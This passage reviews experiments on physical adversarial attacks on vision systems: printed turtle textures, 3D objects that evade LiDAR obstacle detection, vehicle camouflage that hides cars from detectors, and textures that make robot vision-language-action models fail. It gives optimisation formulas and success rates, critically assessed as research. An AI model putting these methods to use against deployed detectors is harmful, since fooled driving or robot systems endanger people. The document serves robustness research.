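The viewpoints are also hard to compare, because the photographer chose them by hand while the renders used random rotations, including views from directly below. The photographed views may have been easier to classify, since the control prints were labelled correctly every time, but the simulated objects with ordinary textures only 68.8% of the time. This difference may have more to do with the objects than with the viewpoints. In the workshop paper's sample renders, the ordinary baseball gets a probability of 100% for the correct label in all eight views, and the ordinary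 turtle at least 90% in seven of eight. For the printed turtle, any of ImageNet's five turtle categories also counted as correct. Easy views would in any case favour the correct label and work against the attack, unless the adversarial texture happened to be strongest in those views.

Each texture was also printed only once. Since colours varied between prints, a second turtle from the same file might have scored differently, and the experiment gives no estimate of the difference.

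The turtle and baseball show that one can compute a texture in a renderer, have it printed commercially, and get a chosen wrong label in most photographs of the object. Two objects are too few to estimate how much adversariality a typical texture loses between the renderer and the photograph.

### Twenty objects and eleven classifiers

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*. They printed 20 objects and also asked whether an object made to mislead one classifier would mislead others. Like EOT, their method, TT3D, aims to make a classifier output a chosen wrong label.

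Poor transfer to other classifiers is a serious problem for optimised textures. Huang and colleagues first tried adjusting the colour and position of every point on the mesh directly, with no limit on the change in colour. When they optimised against the classifier ResNet-101, it gave the chosen label in 99.9% of renders, while the ten other classifiers did so in between 0.8% and 8.7%. The pattern depended on details of ResNet-101 that the others did not share.

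TT3D restricts the patterns that the optimisation can produce. It starts from photographs of a real object taken from several sides and fits a neural radiance field to them. This is a small neural network, together with a 3D grid of stored values, that gives the colour at any point in space. The optimisation then adjusts the grid and the network, and the surface colours follow from those. Neighbouring points share grid values, so the speckled noise that works on only one classifier is harder to produce, and the result looks more like a deliberate pattern. The method may also move the points of the mesh slightly. It minimises

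$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\bigl[L_f(\hat I_v(\mathcal{M}_{adv}), y^*)\bigr] + \beta \, R(\mathcal{M}_{adv}, \mathcal{M}),$$

where $L_f$ is small when the classifier gives the altered object $\mathcal{M}_{adv}$ the chosen label $y^*$ from viewpoint $v$. $R$ penalises differences from the original object $\mathcal{M}$ in appearance and shape, as well as rough or tangled surfaces. For the printed objects, Huang and colleagues added random changes of pose, distance, contrast and blur in the manner of EOT.

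They optimised half of the printed objects against ResNet-101 and half against DenseNet-121. They set each object in front of three backgrounds and circled it with a smartphone for about 20 seconds, taking 200 frames per background. They also rendered their simulated objects with two programs that the optimisation had not used, MeshLab and Blender. The table shows how often the classifiers gave the chosen wrong label, with the results for photographs averaged over the three backgrounds.

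| Optimised against | Tested on | Original renderer | MeshLab | Blender | Photographed prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-101 | 89% | 61% | 84% | 83% |
| ResNet-101 | ten other classifiers | 65% | 49% | 48% | 52% |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 | 97% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| DenseNet-121 | ten other classifiers | 51% | 39% | 35% | 38% |

The printed objects scored 6 to 14 points lower than the simulated ones on the classifier used for the optimisation. On other classifiers, the simulated objects already scored lower, and the printed ones scored 13 to 14 points below them. Many of the errors therefore reappear after printing, even on classifiers not used in the optimisation.

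In the MeshLab and Blender columns, changing the renderer reduced the success rate on the ten other classifiers by 12 to 17 points, about as much as printing and photographing the objects did. Huang and colleagues call this "no significant performance degradation", which understates the drop. Much of the loss seen with physical objects may come just from leaving the renderer in which the texture was optimised. If so, testing in a second renderer could predict that loss without printing anything, though the similar averages don't show that the same objects or views fail in both tests.

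Results for individual classifiers varied widely around the averages. For objects optimised against ResNet-101, the rate on VGG-16, an older network, fell from 58% in renders to 27% in photographs. On Swin-B, a newer transformer-based design, it fell only from 70% to 68%. The background could affect the rate even more than the printing did. ResNet-50 gave the chosen label in 46% and 42% of frames with two of the backgrounds, and in 85% with the third. The optimisation used a plain white background, so changing the background also changed the conditions the objects were made for.

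As with the turtle, the simulated and physical figures describe different sets of objects. The simulated rates come from 100 objects, each rendered from 100 random viewpoints. Huang and colleagues don't say how they selected the objects they printed or give separate simulated scores for them. The physical frames also don't show the objects' undersides. The percentages for each background come from 2,000 frames, but successive frames are less than two degrees apart, so the effective sample size is closer to ten, the number of printed objects.

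Huang and colleagues report no control prints. This hardly affects the rates for the chosen label, but without controls the photographs can't show how many of the errors with other wrong labels come from the texture and how many from the print.

### Printed shapes and laser sensors

TT3D changes an object's shape as well as its texture, but most of its success comes from the texture. For objects optimised against ResNet-101, allowing shape changes raised the success rate on the ten other classifiers by 0.5 to 16 percentage points in renders. When Huang and colleagues changed only the shape and required the object to look natural, they could almost never make a classifier output an arbitrarily chosen label. According to their comparison of methods, MeshAdv, an earlier method that optimised meshes against image classifiers, was not tested physically.

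Adversarial objects for LiDAR rely mainly on shape, because paint has little influence on where a laser sensor places a surface. The obstacle detector receives a cloud of points rather than an image, so this is not strictly image classification, but the experiments follow the same steps of optimising the object with a simulated sensor, printing it, and scanning the print.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, started with a cube and moved the vertices of its mesh until the obstacle detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform, missed it. They simulated a sensor by tracing laser beams in the same directions as a real one, and inserted the resulting points into a scan of a real road. Apollo divides the area around the car into cells and counts the points in each, which creates a problem that image attacks don't face.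 As the shape changes gradually, a count stays the same and then jumps by one, so it gives the optimisation no direction to follow. Cao and colleagues substituted a soft count, in which each point contributes fractions to several neighbouring cells and the fractions change smoothly as the point moves. They also penalised large or jagged changes, partly to keep the shape printable.

In simulation, each object was tested at 45 combinations of position and orientation. Objects with 50 cm edges escaped detection in 32 cases (71%) and objects with 75 cm edges in 23 (51%). For the physical test, a shape was optimised over a set of positions and orientations together, much as in EOT. In simulation, this hid the object at all nine positions used for the optimisation. At new positions, it succeeded in 96 of 100 trials up to 50 cm away and 91 of 100 between 50 cm and 1 m.

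Then they printed the object at full size, put it on a road and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past it. Apollo did not detect the object in any of the 36 frames. As a control, they placed a plain box of the same size at the same spot, and Apollo detected it in 12 of 18 frames.

That control shows that the detector can find an ordinary box there, so the optimised shape made a difference. But the detector also missed the box in a third of the frames, which means the optimisation cannot account for all 36 misses. All 36 frames show a single printed shape on one stretch of road, so they provide little evidence about other shapes or roads.

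Printing limits an object's size and shape. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, gives the maximum size of printed objects as 45 by 45 by 41 cm, far smaller than a car or a person. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), which optimised shapes to escape camera and laser detection together, used a commercial tool to check whether a printing service could make each object. It also checked that every mesh was watertight, because a surface with holes encloses no volume. Simplifying the mesh made objects easier to print but lowered the success rate, since it slightly changed the optimised shape.

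The size limit still affects recent experiments. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) concerns groups of vehicles that share what their sensors detect. An attacker places an object that one vehicle detects clearly but another misses from a different position, so their reports conflict. Making the optimised shapes accurately at full size would have required industrial manufacturing, so the researchers printed them at a scale of 1:35 and built full-size versions of the unoptimised starting shapes by hand.

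The small prints returned laser points roughly as intended. Two designs showed a clear outline from behind, while a hollow one returned almost no points because the beams passed through it. The hand-built versions showed that the basic geometry still works when built roughly. Neither experiment tested an optimised shape of the intended size with a vehicle's sensor, so the gain from the optimisation itself has not been tested at full size.

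### Printed objects and newer models

No one appears to have published a retest of the turtle or the baseball on a classifier newer than Inception-v3. A rough retest would be easy, because Athalye and colleagues reproduced all 100 photographs of each object in their appendix, and anyone could run them through a current model.

The turtle's texture was computed from the inner workings of one classifier and was not optimised to fool any other. Huang and colleagues' experiment with directly adjusted mesh colours suggests that the texture might fail on most other classifiers, including ones from the same period. So if a 2026 model called the turtle a turtle, the model could be resistant to such textures, or it could be that nobody had optimised this one against it. To tell these apart, someone would have to compute a new texture for the new model and print a new turtle.

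The closest work to that experiment is *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which attacked four open vision-language-action models from 2024 and 2025. These models take a camera image and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The attack tried to find a texture for the object the robot should pick up that would make the task fail. A task lasts hundreds of frames, and a mistake matters more at some moments than others, so the optimisation gave extra weight to frames where the scene was changing quickly. In one example, the moment of grasping received a weight of 0.90, against 0.20 at the start.

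In simulation, Chen and colleagues' textures produced failure rates of 80.8% to 88.1% when the researchers varied the camera angle, the object's rotation or its position. With printed objects and a real robot arm, the rates were 66.8% to 67.6% over 100 trials per task. Flat printed patches produced lower failure rates on the same robot, at 40.8% to 50.8% without EOT optimisation and 49.8% to 56.6% with it.

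A loss of 13 to 21 points is similar to the losses with TT3D, but the failures aren't equivalent, because a robot can drop an object for reasons unrelated to its texture. One of the four models, OpenVLA, failed 24.1% of simulated tasks with ordinary textures and 88.1% with optimised ones. Repainting the objects in plain red, green, blue or yellow raised its failure rate by less than 9 points, so an unfamiliar colour explains only a little of the effect. For the real robot, Chen and colleagues printed both ordinary and optimised versions of the objects, so the printed material was the same in both. The physical trials varied only the object's position, so they were a milder test of viewpoint than the simulation.

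Newer models can misidentify ordinary 3D prints that were not optimised to fool them. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025), in *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, asked eight open vision-language models to describe ten real tools and ten 3D-printed ones, photographed from above. The printed tools had plain colours and no misleading pattern. One model described a black printed bolt as a firearm, and another described a black wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling.

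CIDEr, a score that compares a caption's wording with a human description, fell for all eight models. Qwen 2.5 VL, which scored highest on the real tools, fell from 1.43 to 0.60 on the prints. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two sets contained mostly different items (the real ones included a multimeter and tweezers, and the prints included several nuts and bolts). The human descriptions of the prints also all contained the word "plastic", which a model could omit and still recognise the object. On ROUGE, another measure of shared wording, four of the eight models scored higher on the prints. Differences in wording don't explain mistaking a bolt for a firearm, however.

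Such errors make control prints more important for vision-language models than they were for the turtle. If a model classified a printed bolt with an optimised texture as a gun, the texture might not be the cause, because the model might also classify a plain black bolt as a gun.

No published experiment seems to have tested any of the leading vision-language models of 2026 on a printed optimised object. Huang and colleagues tested BLIP, an older captioning model, but only on renders of their objects against a white background. The chosen wrong label appeared in 32% of BLIP's captions, although the objects had been optimised against an image classifier, not BLIP.

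## Printed patches and surface textures

Most experimenters put an optimised pattern on a real object by printing it on paper and attaching the print, instead of 3D-printing the whole object. Every step from the image file to the final photograph changes the pattern's colour values.

### From the file to the photograph

A screen makes colours by emitting red, green and blue light, while printed inks make them by absorbing part of the light that falls on the paper. Inks cannot reproduce a screen's most saturated colours, so the printer software substitutes the nearest printable ones. The range of brightness also shrinks, because white can be no brighter than the paper and black ink still reflects a little light. As a result, colours that were far apart in the file end up closer together in print, and some different colours come out the same.

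Ink and paper can also be shiny. Where the surface reflects a lamp or the sky towards the camera, the reflection adds roughly the same amount to the red, green and blue values. Suppose two neighbouring spots have brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reflection that adds 0.6 to both would bring them to 0.8 and 1.2, but the camera cannot record more than 1, so the difference between the spots shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. The reflection moves across the surface as the camera moves, so photographs taken from different positions lose different parts of the pattern.

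A car bonnet curves in two directions, so a flat printed sheet won't fit it without cutting or stretching. Cuts leave seams, where the pattern jumps or a strip of the object shows through. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) describes two ways of covering a model car. If the optimisation produced a map of the car's whole surface, the experimenters paste each printed piece in its own place. If it produced a single square tile, they enlarge and repeat the tile until it covers the car.

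Distance removes fine detail. When the camera moves twice as far away, the object covers half as many pixels in each direction, and each pixel averages the colours over four times the area. Black and white squares turn grey once they are smaller than a pixel. The lens also blurs neighbouring colours together, especially when the object is out of focus.

The camera then processes the recorded values. Exposure multiplies them all by about the same factor and cuts off the brightest. White balance multiplies red, green and blue by different factors to compensate for the colour of the light. Phones also remove noise, sharpen edges and compress the file, and these steps make each pixel's new value depend on its neighbours.

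Steps that mix neighbouring pixels disrupt faint patterns the most. Kurakin and colleagues tested this digitally on 1,000 photographs, altering each colour value by at most 16 out of 255. Changing the brightness or contrast restored the correct label for less than 5% of the misclassified images with two of their three methods of alteration, and for less than 20% with the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it for up to 80% or 90% with the methods that alter the image in many small steps. Patterns of large, strongly coloured areas should survive blurring much better, so lighting matters relatively more for them.

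### Allowing for the printer

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned glasses frames that misled face recognition systems. Their optimisation included a penalty for colours that the printer could not reproduce, called the non-printability score. For a pixel with colour $\hat p$, it is

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|,$$

where $P$ is a list of printable colours and $|\hat p - p|$ is the distance between two colours. To obtain the list, one prints a chart of many colours and photographs it. The score of a whole pattern is the sum over its pixels.

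The penalty for a pixel is the product of its distances from each printable colour, so it is zero if the pixel matches one of those colours. Suppose a printer could make only three shades of grey, with brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A pixel of 0.5 has a penalty of 0, a pixel of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, and a pixel of 1.0 has a penalty of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. The optimisation adds this penalty to its main objective, so it uses an unprintable colour only where that colour helps the attack enough to outweigh the penalty.

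The list is valid only for one printer, one kind of paper and the light in which someone photographed the chart. The alternative is to optimise over random colour errors, as Athalye and colleagues did for the turtle. This requires no measurements and also covers changes in lighting and exposure. But the pattern must tolerate larger errors than any one printer would make, which rules out some patterns that would work on a particular printer.

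The vehicle camouflages discussed below mostly follow the second approach. For *ACTIVE* (2023), the researchers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and scale of the texture during the optimisation. Both they and the researchers behind *FCA* (2021) also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, with a term of the form

$$\sum_{(a,b)} (c_a - c_b)^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are neighbouring pixels with colour values $c_a$ and $c_b$. The reason is that a camera is unlikely to capture abrupt changes accurately. Neither objective contains a printability term.

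Practical constraints on a camouflage texture can weaken it. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024), constrained textures were easier to apply than unconstrained ones but hid vehicles less well.

### Photographed printouts, patches and stop signs

Kurakin and colleagues used neither remedy, because they wanted to know whether altered images would survive printing without help. They printed altered and original images side by side on an office printer, then photographed the pages by hand with a phone in ordinary indoor light. A program used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and cut out each image. Each test started from 102 images.

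With a one-step method at the strongest setting, Inception-v3 correctly labelled 36.3% of the altered images as digital files and 36.4% in photographs of the printouts. The destruction rate was 12.5%, so some errors disappeared in the photographs and new ones replaced them. Another method, which moves an image step by step towards the label that the classifier considers least likely, reduced accuracy on the files to 1.0%. It lost most of its effect when the images were printed and photographed, with accuracy recovering to 60.0%, compared with 71.1% for photographs of the unaltered images.

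In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a conspicuous pattern instead of a faint one. According to *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers* (Pestana, Liu and colleagues, 2021), Brown's team printed patches, added them to various scenes and photographed the results, and the patches fooled a classifier in many different settings.

A patch can also cause an error simply because it covers something. Pestana and colleagues put a plain black patch on a rendered car, and this was enough to change the confidence of several ImageNet classifiers and some of their labels. A plain patch of the same size is therefore a sensible control for an optimised one. (Researchers also print patches to test whether a classifier relies on a suspected feature, which is a different use.)

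In 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that a moving car sees a stop sign from many distances and angles, so an alteration that works in some of these views will fail in others. In a second paper that year, *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs*, they examined the stickers that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues had designed for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. The stickers fooled a classifier given pictures cropped to the sign, but standard object detectors, which search the whole scene, still found the sign.

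Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues replied with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They optimised new posters and stickers against a detector, which then missed the stop sign in most frames of their videos. They also made stickers that caused a detector to report objects that weren't there. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) attributes the success of attacks on detectors after 2017 to changes in the loss function and to accounting for region proposals, the candidate areas that some detectors pick out before labelling them.

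Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the stickers they examined, but not about detectors in general. Their point about distance and angle remained important. Changes in distance and angle are a harder problem when the object is a car than when it is a stop sign, because a sign is flat and drivers see it mostly from the front.

### How a detector can fail

An ImageNet classifier always gives some label. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, and the list can be empty. The detector can fail on a car by drawing no box, labeling the box "truck", or putting the box in the wrong place.

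Researchers check whether a predicted box is in the right place by calculating its intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. The usual minimum is 0.5, which a box of the right size just reaches if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

Most camouflage papers report average precision at this threshold, written AP@0.5. AP is computed by sorting all the boxes labelled "car" by score and working down the list. Precision is the share of the boxes so far that are correct, recall is the share of all the cars found so far, and AP is the average precision over all levels of recall. A low AP means the camouflage works. AP differs from a detection rate because false boxes elsewhere in the picture can lower it, but the two are close when each picture contains one car and few false boxes.

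The aim is usually to make the detector miss the object, not to produce a particular wrong label. *VFACamou* (2026), which prints textures for people rather than vehicles, counts a video frame as a success if the detector misses the person. *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* (2021) instead designs camouflages to produce a chosen label from any viewpoint.

Detectors miss ordinary cars too, so an ordinary car serves as the control. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that most of these camouflages target, on a simulated car with normal paint. YOLOv3's average precision was 97.6% from ground level but 45.3% when the camera pointed down at 60 degrees.

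### Designing a camouflage in a driving simulator

Many of these researchers design their textures with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. Its renders are fairly realistic, but its renderer does not provide the direction in which to change each texture pixel, so the optimisation needs a workaround.

In *CAMOU*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate the simulator and detector together. Given a camouflage, the network predicts how well the detector will find the car. They alternated between training this network and using it to search for the camouflage with the lowest predicted score.

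For *FCA*, the researchers drew the car with a simpler renderer through which they could calculate directions, then pasted it over the car in a CARLA image. If $O$ is the drawn car, $I$ is the CARLA image, and $m$ is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere, the result is

$$I_{adv} = m \cdot O + (1 - m) \cdot I.$$

The optimisation then lowered a weighted sum of three quantities: the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the detector's confidence that the box contains any object, and the probability it assigns to that object being a car. These correspond to the ways a detector can fail.

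*ACTIVE* tested the *FCA* texture on YOLOv3 in the texture's original composite images, where the simpler renderer left out reflections and the car's AP was 52.1%. When CARLA rendered the whole car with the same texture, the AP rose to 92.3%, against 99.6% for normal paint, because reflections on the metallic body hid most of the pattern.

One camouflage method uses a neural network that learns from the CARLA driving simulator how light and shadow change a colour on each part of the car. For every pixel, the network predicts one number to multiply the new colour by and another to add to it. With the resulting camouflage, the detector's average precision (AP) was 1.3% on the images used in the optimisation and 7.3% on full CARLA renders. *RAUCA* (2024) criticises earlier methods for leaving out shadows or placing the texture inexactly.

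In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual 3D model of the vehicle with a Gaussian splatting reconstruction. In ordinary splatting, each coloured blob can look different from different directions. The optimisation can therefore give the same piece of bodywork one pattern when seen from the left and another when seen from the right, which is impossible to print. To prevent this, Lou and colleagues stored the colour of the surface separately from the light that falls on it, and optimised only the surface colour.

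They also changed how the optimisation chooses its conditions. EOT minimises the average, so a camouflage can score well and still fail badly from a low angle in poor light. Lou and colleagues keep a difficulty score $s_i$ for every combination $c_i$ of angle, distance and lighting, and choose the next one with probability

$$P(c_i) = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours difficult combinations. In simulation, this step lowered the car's AP on YOLOv3 from 6.5% to 2.3%.

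A distant car covers few pixels, so each render shows only scattered points of its texture, and the optimisation leaves the points between them unchanged. Liang and colleagues copied each change to the nearest unchanged points, which lowered the simulated AP from 11.8% to 3.5%.

Unlike methods that model the object in 3D, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) alters vehicles directly in photographs. It acknowledges that it does not explicitly model their geometry, material or viewpoint.

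### Simulated and printed results

Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for an ordinary car, then for a camouflaged one. The first four rows show the percentage of correct detections, and the other rows show AP@0.5. Each printed result comes from a single camouflaged model car.

| Camouflage | Detector | Simulated | Printed | Model car, photographs per camouflage, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
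| *CAMOU*, as tested for *FCA* | YOLOv5 | 92.1 → 74.0 | 100 → 72.2 | toy car, 144, one phone |
| *FCA* | YOLOv5 | 92.1 → 32.1 | 100 → 65.3 | toy car, 144, one phone |
| *FCA* | Faster R-CNN | 86.0 → 34.0 | 88.9 → 24.3 | toy car, 144, one phone |
| *FCA* | Mask R-CNN | 89.2 → 30.8 | 96.5 → 29.2 | toy car, 144, one phone |
| *ACTIVE* | YOLOv3 | 86.0 → 22.6 | 90.8 → 8.8 | 1:10, 240, one phone |
| *ACTIVE* | YOLOv7 | 92.5 → 41.6 | 95.0 → 48.8 | 1:10, 240, one phone |
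| Liang and colleagues, printed by Lou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 90.2 → 2.2 | 91.3 → 56.2 | 1:24, about 1,200, camera not named |
| Lou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 52.5 → 2.3 | 91.3 → 28.4 | 1:24, about 1,200, camera not named |

The printed *ACTIVE* car did better against YOLOv3 than the simulated ones. Its AP of 8.75% corresponds to 21 of the 240 photographs, while the ordinary car's 90.83% corresponds to 218. This doesn't mean that printing improves a camouflage, because the researchers printed the texture that had performed best against YOLOv3 and tested it only on a Tesla Model 3, while the simulated figure is an average over five kinds of car.

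When printed, the *FCA* texture lost about half of its effect on YOLOv5 but none on Faster R-CNN or Mask R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN result is surprising, because the same texture had reduced that detector's AP only from 87.8% to 74.1% in full CARLA renders. The likely explanation is that the pattern was printed on paper, while the simulated car had a metallic finish that reflected light. The physical test was easier than the simulation in that respect, so it gives little reason to expect the pattern to work as glossy paint on a real car.

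None of the experiments in the table used a full-size car. On a scale model, the paper, the ink and the printer's dots are not scaled down with the car. Moving the camera closer corrects for the car's smaller size in the picture, but not for this mismatch.

### Lighting, angle and unusual patterns

Lou and colleagues provide the most informative comparison, because they printed six camouflages for the same model of car and photographed them under the same three kinds of lighting. They tested their own camouflage against those from *ACTIVE*, its predecessor DTA, RAUCA-E2E (a later version of *RAUCA*), Liang and colleagues, and GRAC, a 2025 method that models how light interacts with the surface. The table shows the AP on YOLOv3 in per cent.

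| Printed camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| DTA | 78.7 | 80.4 | 90.7 |
| GRAC | 61.4 | 45.0 | 81.6 |
| Liang and colleagues | 63.5 | 23.5 | 81.5 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 36.1 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| *ACTIVE* | 34.7 | 24.3 | 39.6 |
| Lou and colleagues | 30.3 | 18.5 | 36.4 |

Low light weakened every camouflage. The detector's AP on the ordinary car hardly changed, so the effect did not come from the detector getting better at finding cars in the dark. Dim light adds noise and makes the pattern's colours look more alike, while strong light can push bright colours beyond the range the camera can record.

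The camouflages' simulated scores differed by only a few points and did not predict the much larger differences between the printed versions. In simulated tests by Lou and colleagues, which included several kinds of weather, GRAC, RAUCA-E2E and the camouflage of Liang and colleagues all had an AP between 11% and 15%. When printed, they averaged 63%, 35% and 56% respectively over the three kinds of lighting.

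The sizes of the losses are harder to compare between simulation and photographs than their order. In the simulation by Lou and colleagues, the ordinary car had an AP of only 52.5%, because the test included fog, darkness, views from directly overhead and distances up to 20 metres. They photographed the model car from 30 and 60 degrees above the horizontal, at distances that correspond to about 5 to 12 metres for a full-size car. Their camouflage removed 96% of the ordinary car's AP in simulation and 69% in the photographs, but part of that difference may come from the change of views.

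Results also vary between research groups. The *ACTIVE* camouflage had an AP of 8.8% when its designers printed it and 32.8% when Lou and colleagues did. The method of Liang and colleagues had a simulated AP of 2.2% in their own tests and at least 11% in tests by Lou and colleagues. Carelessness with a rival's method probably doesn't explain this second difference, since the two papers share three authors.

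Camera angle matters because the camouflage doesn't cover the tyres, which are visible at ground level and are a strong cue that the object is a car. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, YOLOv3's average precision for their camouflaged car was 12.5% at ground level and 0% from 15 degrees upwards. The printed version also worked less well from low angles. It worked better from further away, but Liang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because detectors have more trouble with distant cars anyway.

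Detectors also do worse on cars with unusual patterns that nobody optimised to fool them. In the simulations for *ACTIVE*, YOLOv3 had an AP of 90.7% for normal paint, 70.0% for a random pattern and 60.3% for a simple camouflage. The *FCA* texture reduced AP to 76.9%, a smaller drop than the random pattern caused. The printed tests in the tables have no random pattern as a control, so a printed AP of 63% or 83% could be due solely to the pattern being unusual. The 8.8% for *ACTIVE* and the 28.4% for Lou and colleagues are probably too low to explain this way.

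These experiments also provide almost no evidence about differences between cameras. *FCA*, *ACTIVE* and *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* each used a single phone, the last for its 4,032 photographs. So did *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024), whose camouflage reduced the AP on Faster R-CNN to 52.9% in photographs of a 1:24 model. If one phone's noise removal or sharpening preserved a pattern that another's would smooth away, none of these tests would reveal it.

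Most of the detectors are also old. Lou and colleagues tried their camouflage on two larger detectors, GLIP and DINO, but only in simulation. AP fell from 93.9% to 67.5% on GLIP and from 89.9% to 74.2% on DINO, much less than on YOLOv3. Since they had optimised the camouflage against YOLOv3, the smaller drops don't show that the larger detectors are harder to fool.

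## Ordinary objects photographed at the failing pose or lighting

Ordinary objects don't need to be printed, so the rendered scene can be restaged with real ones and photographed. Leclerc and colleagues restaged both renders that the classifier had misclassified and renders it had classified correctly. Alcorn and colleagues had earlier gone from misclassified photographs to renders, which measures something different.

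### Restaging renders in a studio

Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a small classifier that labels 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. They built a digital version of their studio by copying the room's geometry and materials from reference pictures. They took ready-made object models from YCB, a collection of household items, and scanned other objects that they had bought online.

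A scan records a highlight on a shiny surface as a pale patch in the surface's color, and it does not capture how metallic or reflective the surface is. Leclerc and colleagues therefore adjusted the scanned textures by hand, for example by changing the roughness.

They then searched for failures in the digital studio by varying each object's position and orientation within realistic limits, and took five failing and five correct renders of each object from the results.

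To restage a render, the experimenters put the object roughly in place by eye and opened a custom phone app. The app overlaid the render on the live camera picture, either as a translucent image or as outlines, so they could adjust the object and the phone until the two images lined up. They took all the photographs with a handheld iPhone 12 Pro.

An object's outline is a good guide to its pose because it changes when the object shifts, rotates or changes distance from the camera. It works less well for round objects, since a ball has the same outline from every angle. ResNet-18's accuracy also depended less on orientation for symmetric objects such as tennis balls, so this limitation matters less.

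The agreement rate was 85%. Half of the renders had failed, so from this figure alone, the reappearance rate could be anywhere between 70% and 100%. Bowls, mugs and sandals tended to match better than metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more careful textures might raise the agreement, but say a larger study is needed to confirm this. Each object had ten pairs, so two photographs can move its agreement rate from 90% to 70%.

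Part of the remaining 15% may come from chance details of the chosen scenes rather than from the graphics. Leclerc and colleagues don't report re-rendering those scenes with small random changes to check.

The bowl and the mug also show that a classifier's accuracy on renders can be a poor guide to the quality of a 3D model. In simple poses on a white background, ResNet-18 correctly labelled only 17.5% of the bowl's renders and 13.4% of the mug's, compared with 84% and 42% of ImageNet's photographs of those categories. If the studio test used the same models, rejecting them for this low accuracy would have excluded two of the most reliable.

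The 85% figure supports the rendered results about pose, but only for one room and one classifier. Other findings from the same tool were not checked with photographs. In simulation, ResNet-18's average accuracy was five times lower in front of a grey pier than in a factory yard. It usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom in one mountain scene. The studio photographs don't show whether these failures would also occur outdoors.

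### How exact the match has to be

A handheld phone will never reproduce a pose exactly. Alcorn and colleagues measured how much small pose errors could affect classification, though only in renders and for a different classifier, Inception-v3. For each of 30 objects, they took 100 poses that the classifier had labelled correctly, then changed one pose parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives medians.

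| What changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Position, sideways | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Position, up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Rotation about the vertical axis (yaw) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Forward or backward tilt (pitch) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Sideways tilt (roll) | 81% | 9.2° |

The right-hand column shows the smallest harmful change among many attempts, so most shifts of two pixels probably did no harm. Even so, an alignment error of a few degrees could sometimes turn a correct label into a wrong one.

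When correct poses are few and isolated, as they were in these renders, misalignment should cause more disagreements between photograph and render for correctly classified renders than for failures. The effect was probably weaker in the studio of Leclerc and colleagues, where the poses were more ordinary. Still, some of the disagreements in a restaging experiment can come from the photographer's alignment errors.

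### The pose search behind the 97%

Alcorn and colleagues found their poses mainly by random search. They drew every rotation angle uniformly, placed the object's centre anywhere in the frame, and varied its distance over a wide range. Inception-v3 labelled a median of 3.09% of an object's renders correctly, and these correct labels were concentrated at distances closer to the camera. 83% of the sampled poses failed for all 15 four-wheeled vehicles.

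The wrong labels varied so widely that the 30 objects together received 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, even though the search could not alter any object's shape or paint. Alcorn and colleagues then tried to produce specific wrong labels, targeting the 50 most frequent ones for each object. A restricted random search reached the target label in a median of 78% of attempts, compared with 92% for a method that made small trial changes and moved in the direction that raised the label's probability. The method using a differentiable renderer succeeded in only 32%, partly because the directions it computed were noisy, but its set-up was different, so the comparison is inexact.

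When a classifier already fails 97% of the time, a later test can't show a much higher failure rate. Alcorn and colleagues took renders that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence and gave them to AlexNet, an older classifier, which mislabelled 99.9% of them. But in a separate test, AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so knowing that Inception-v3 had failed on a render barely helped predict whether AlexNet would.

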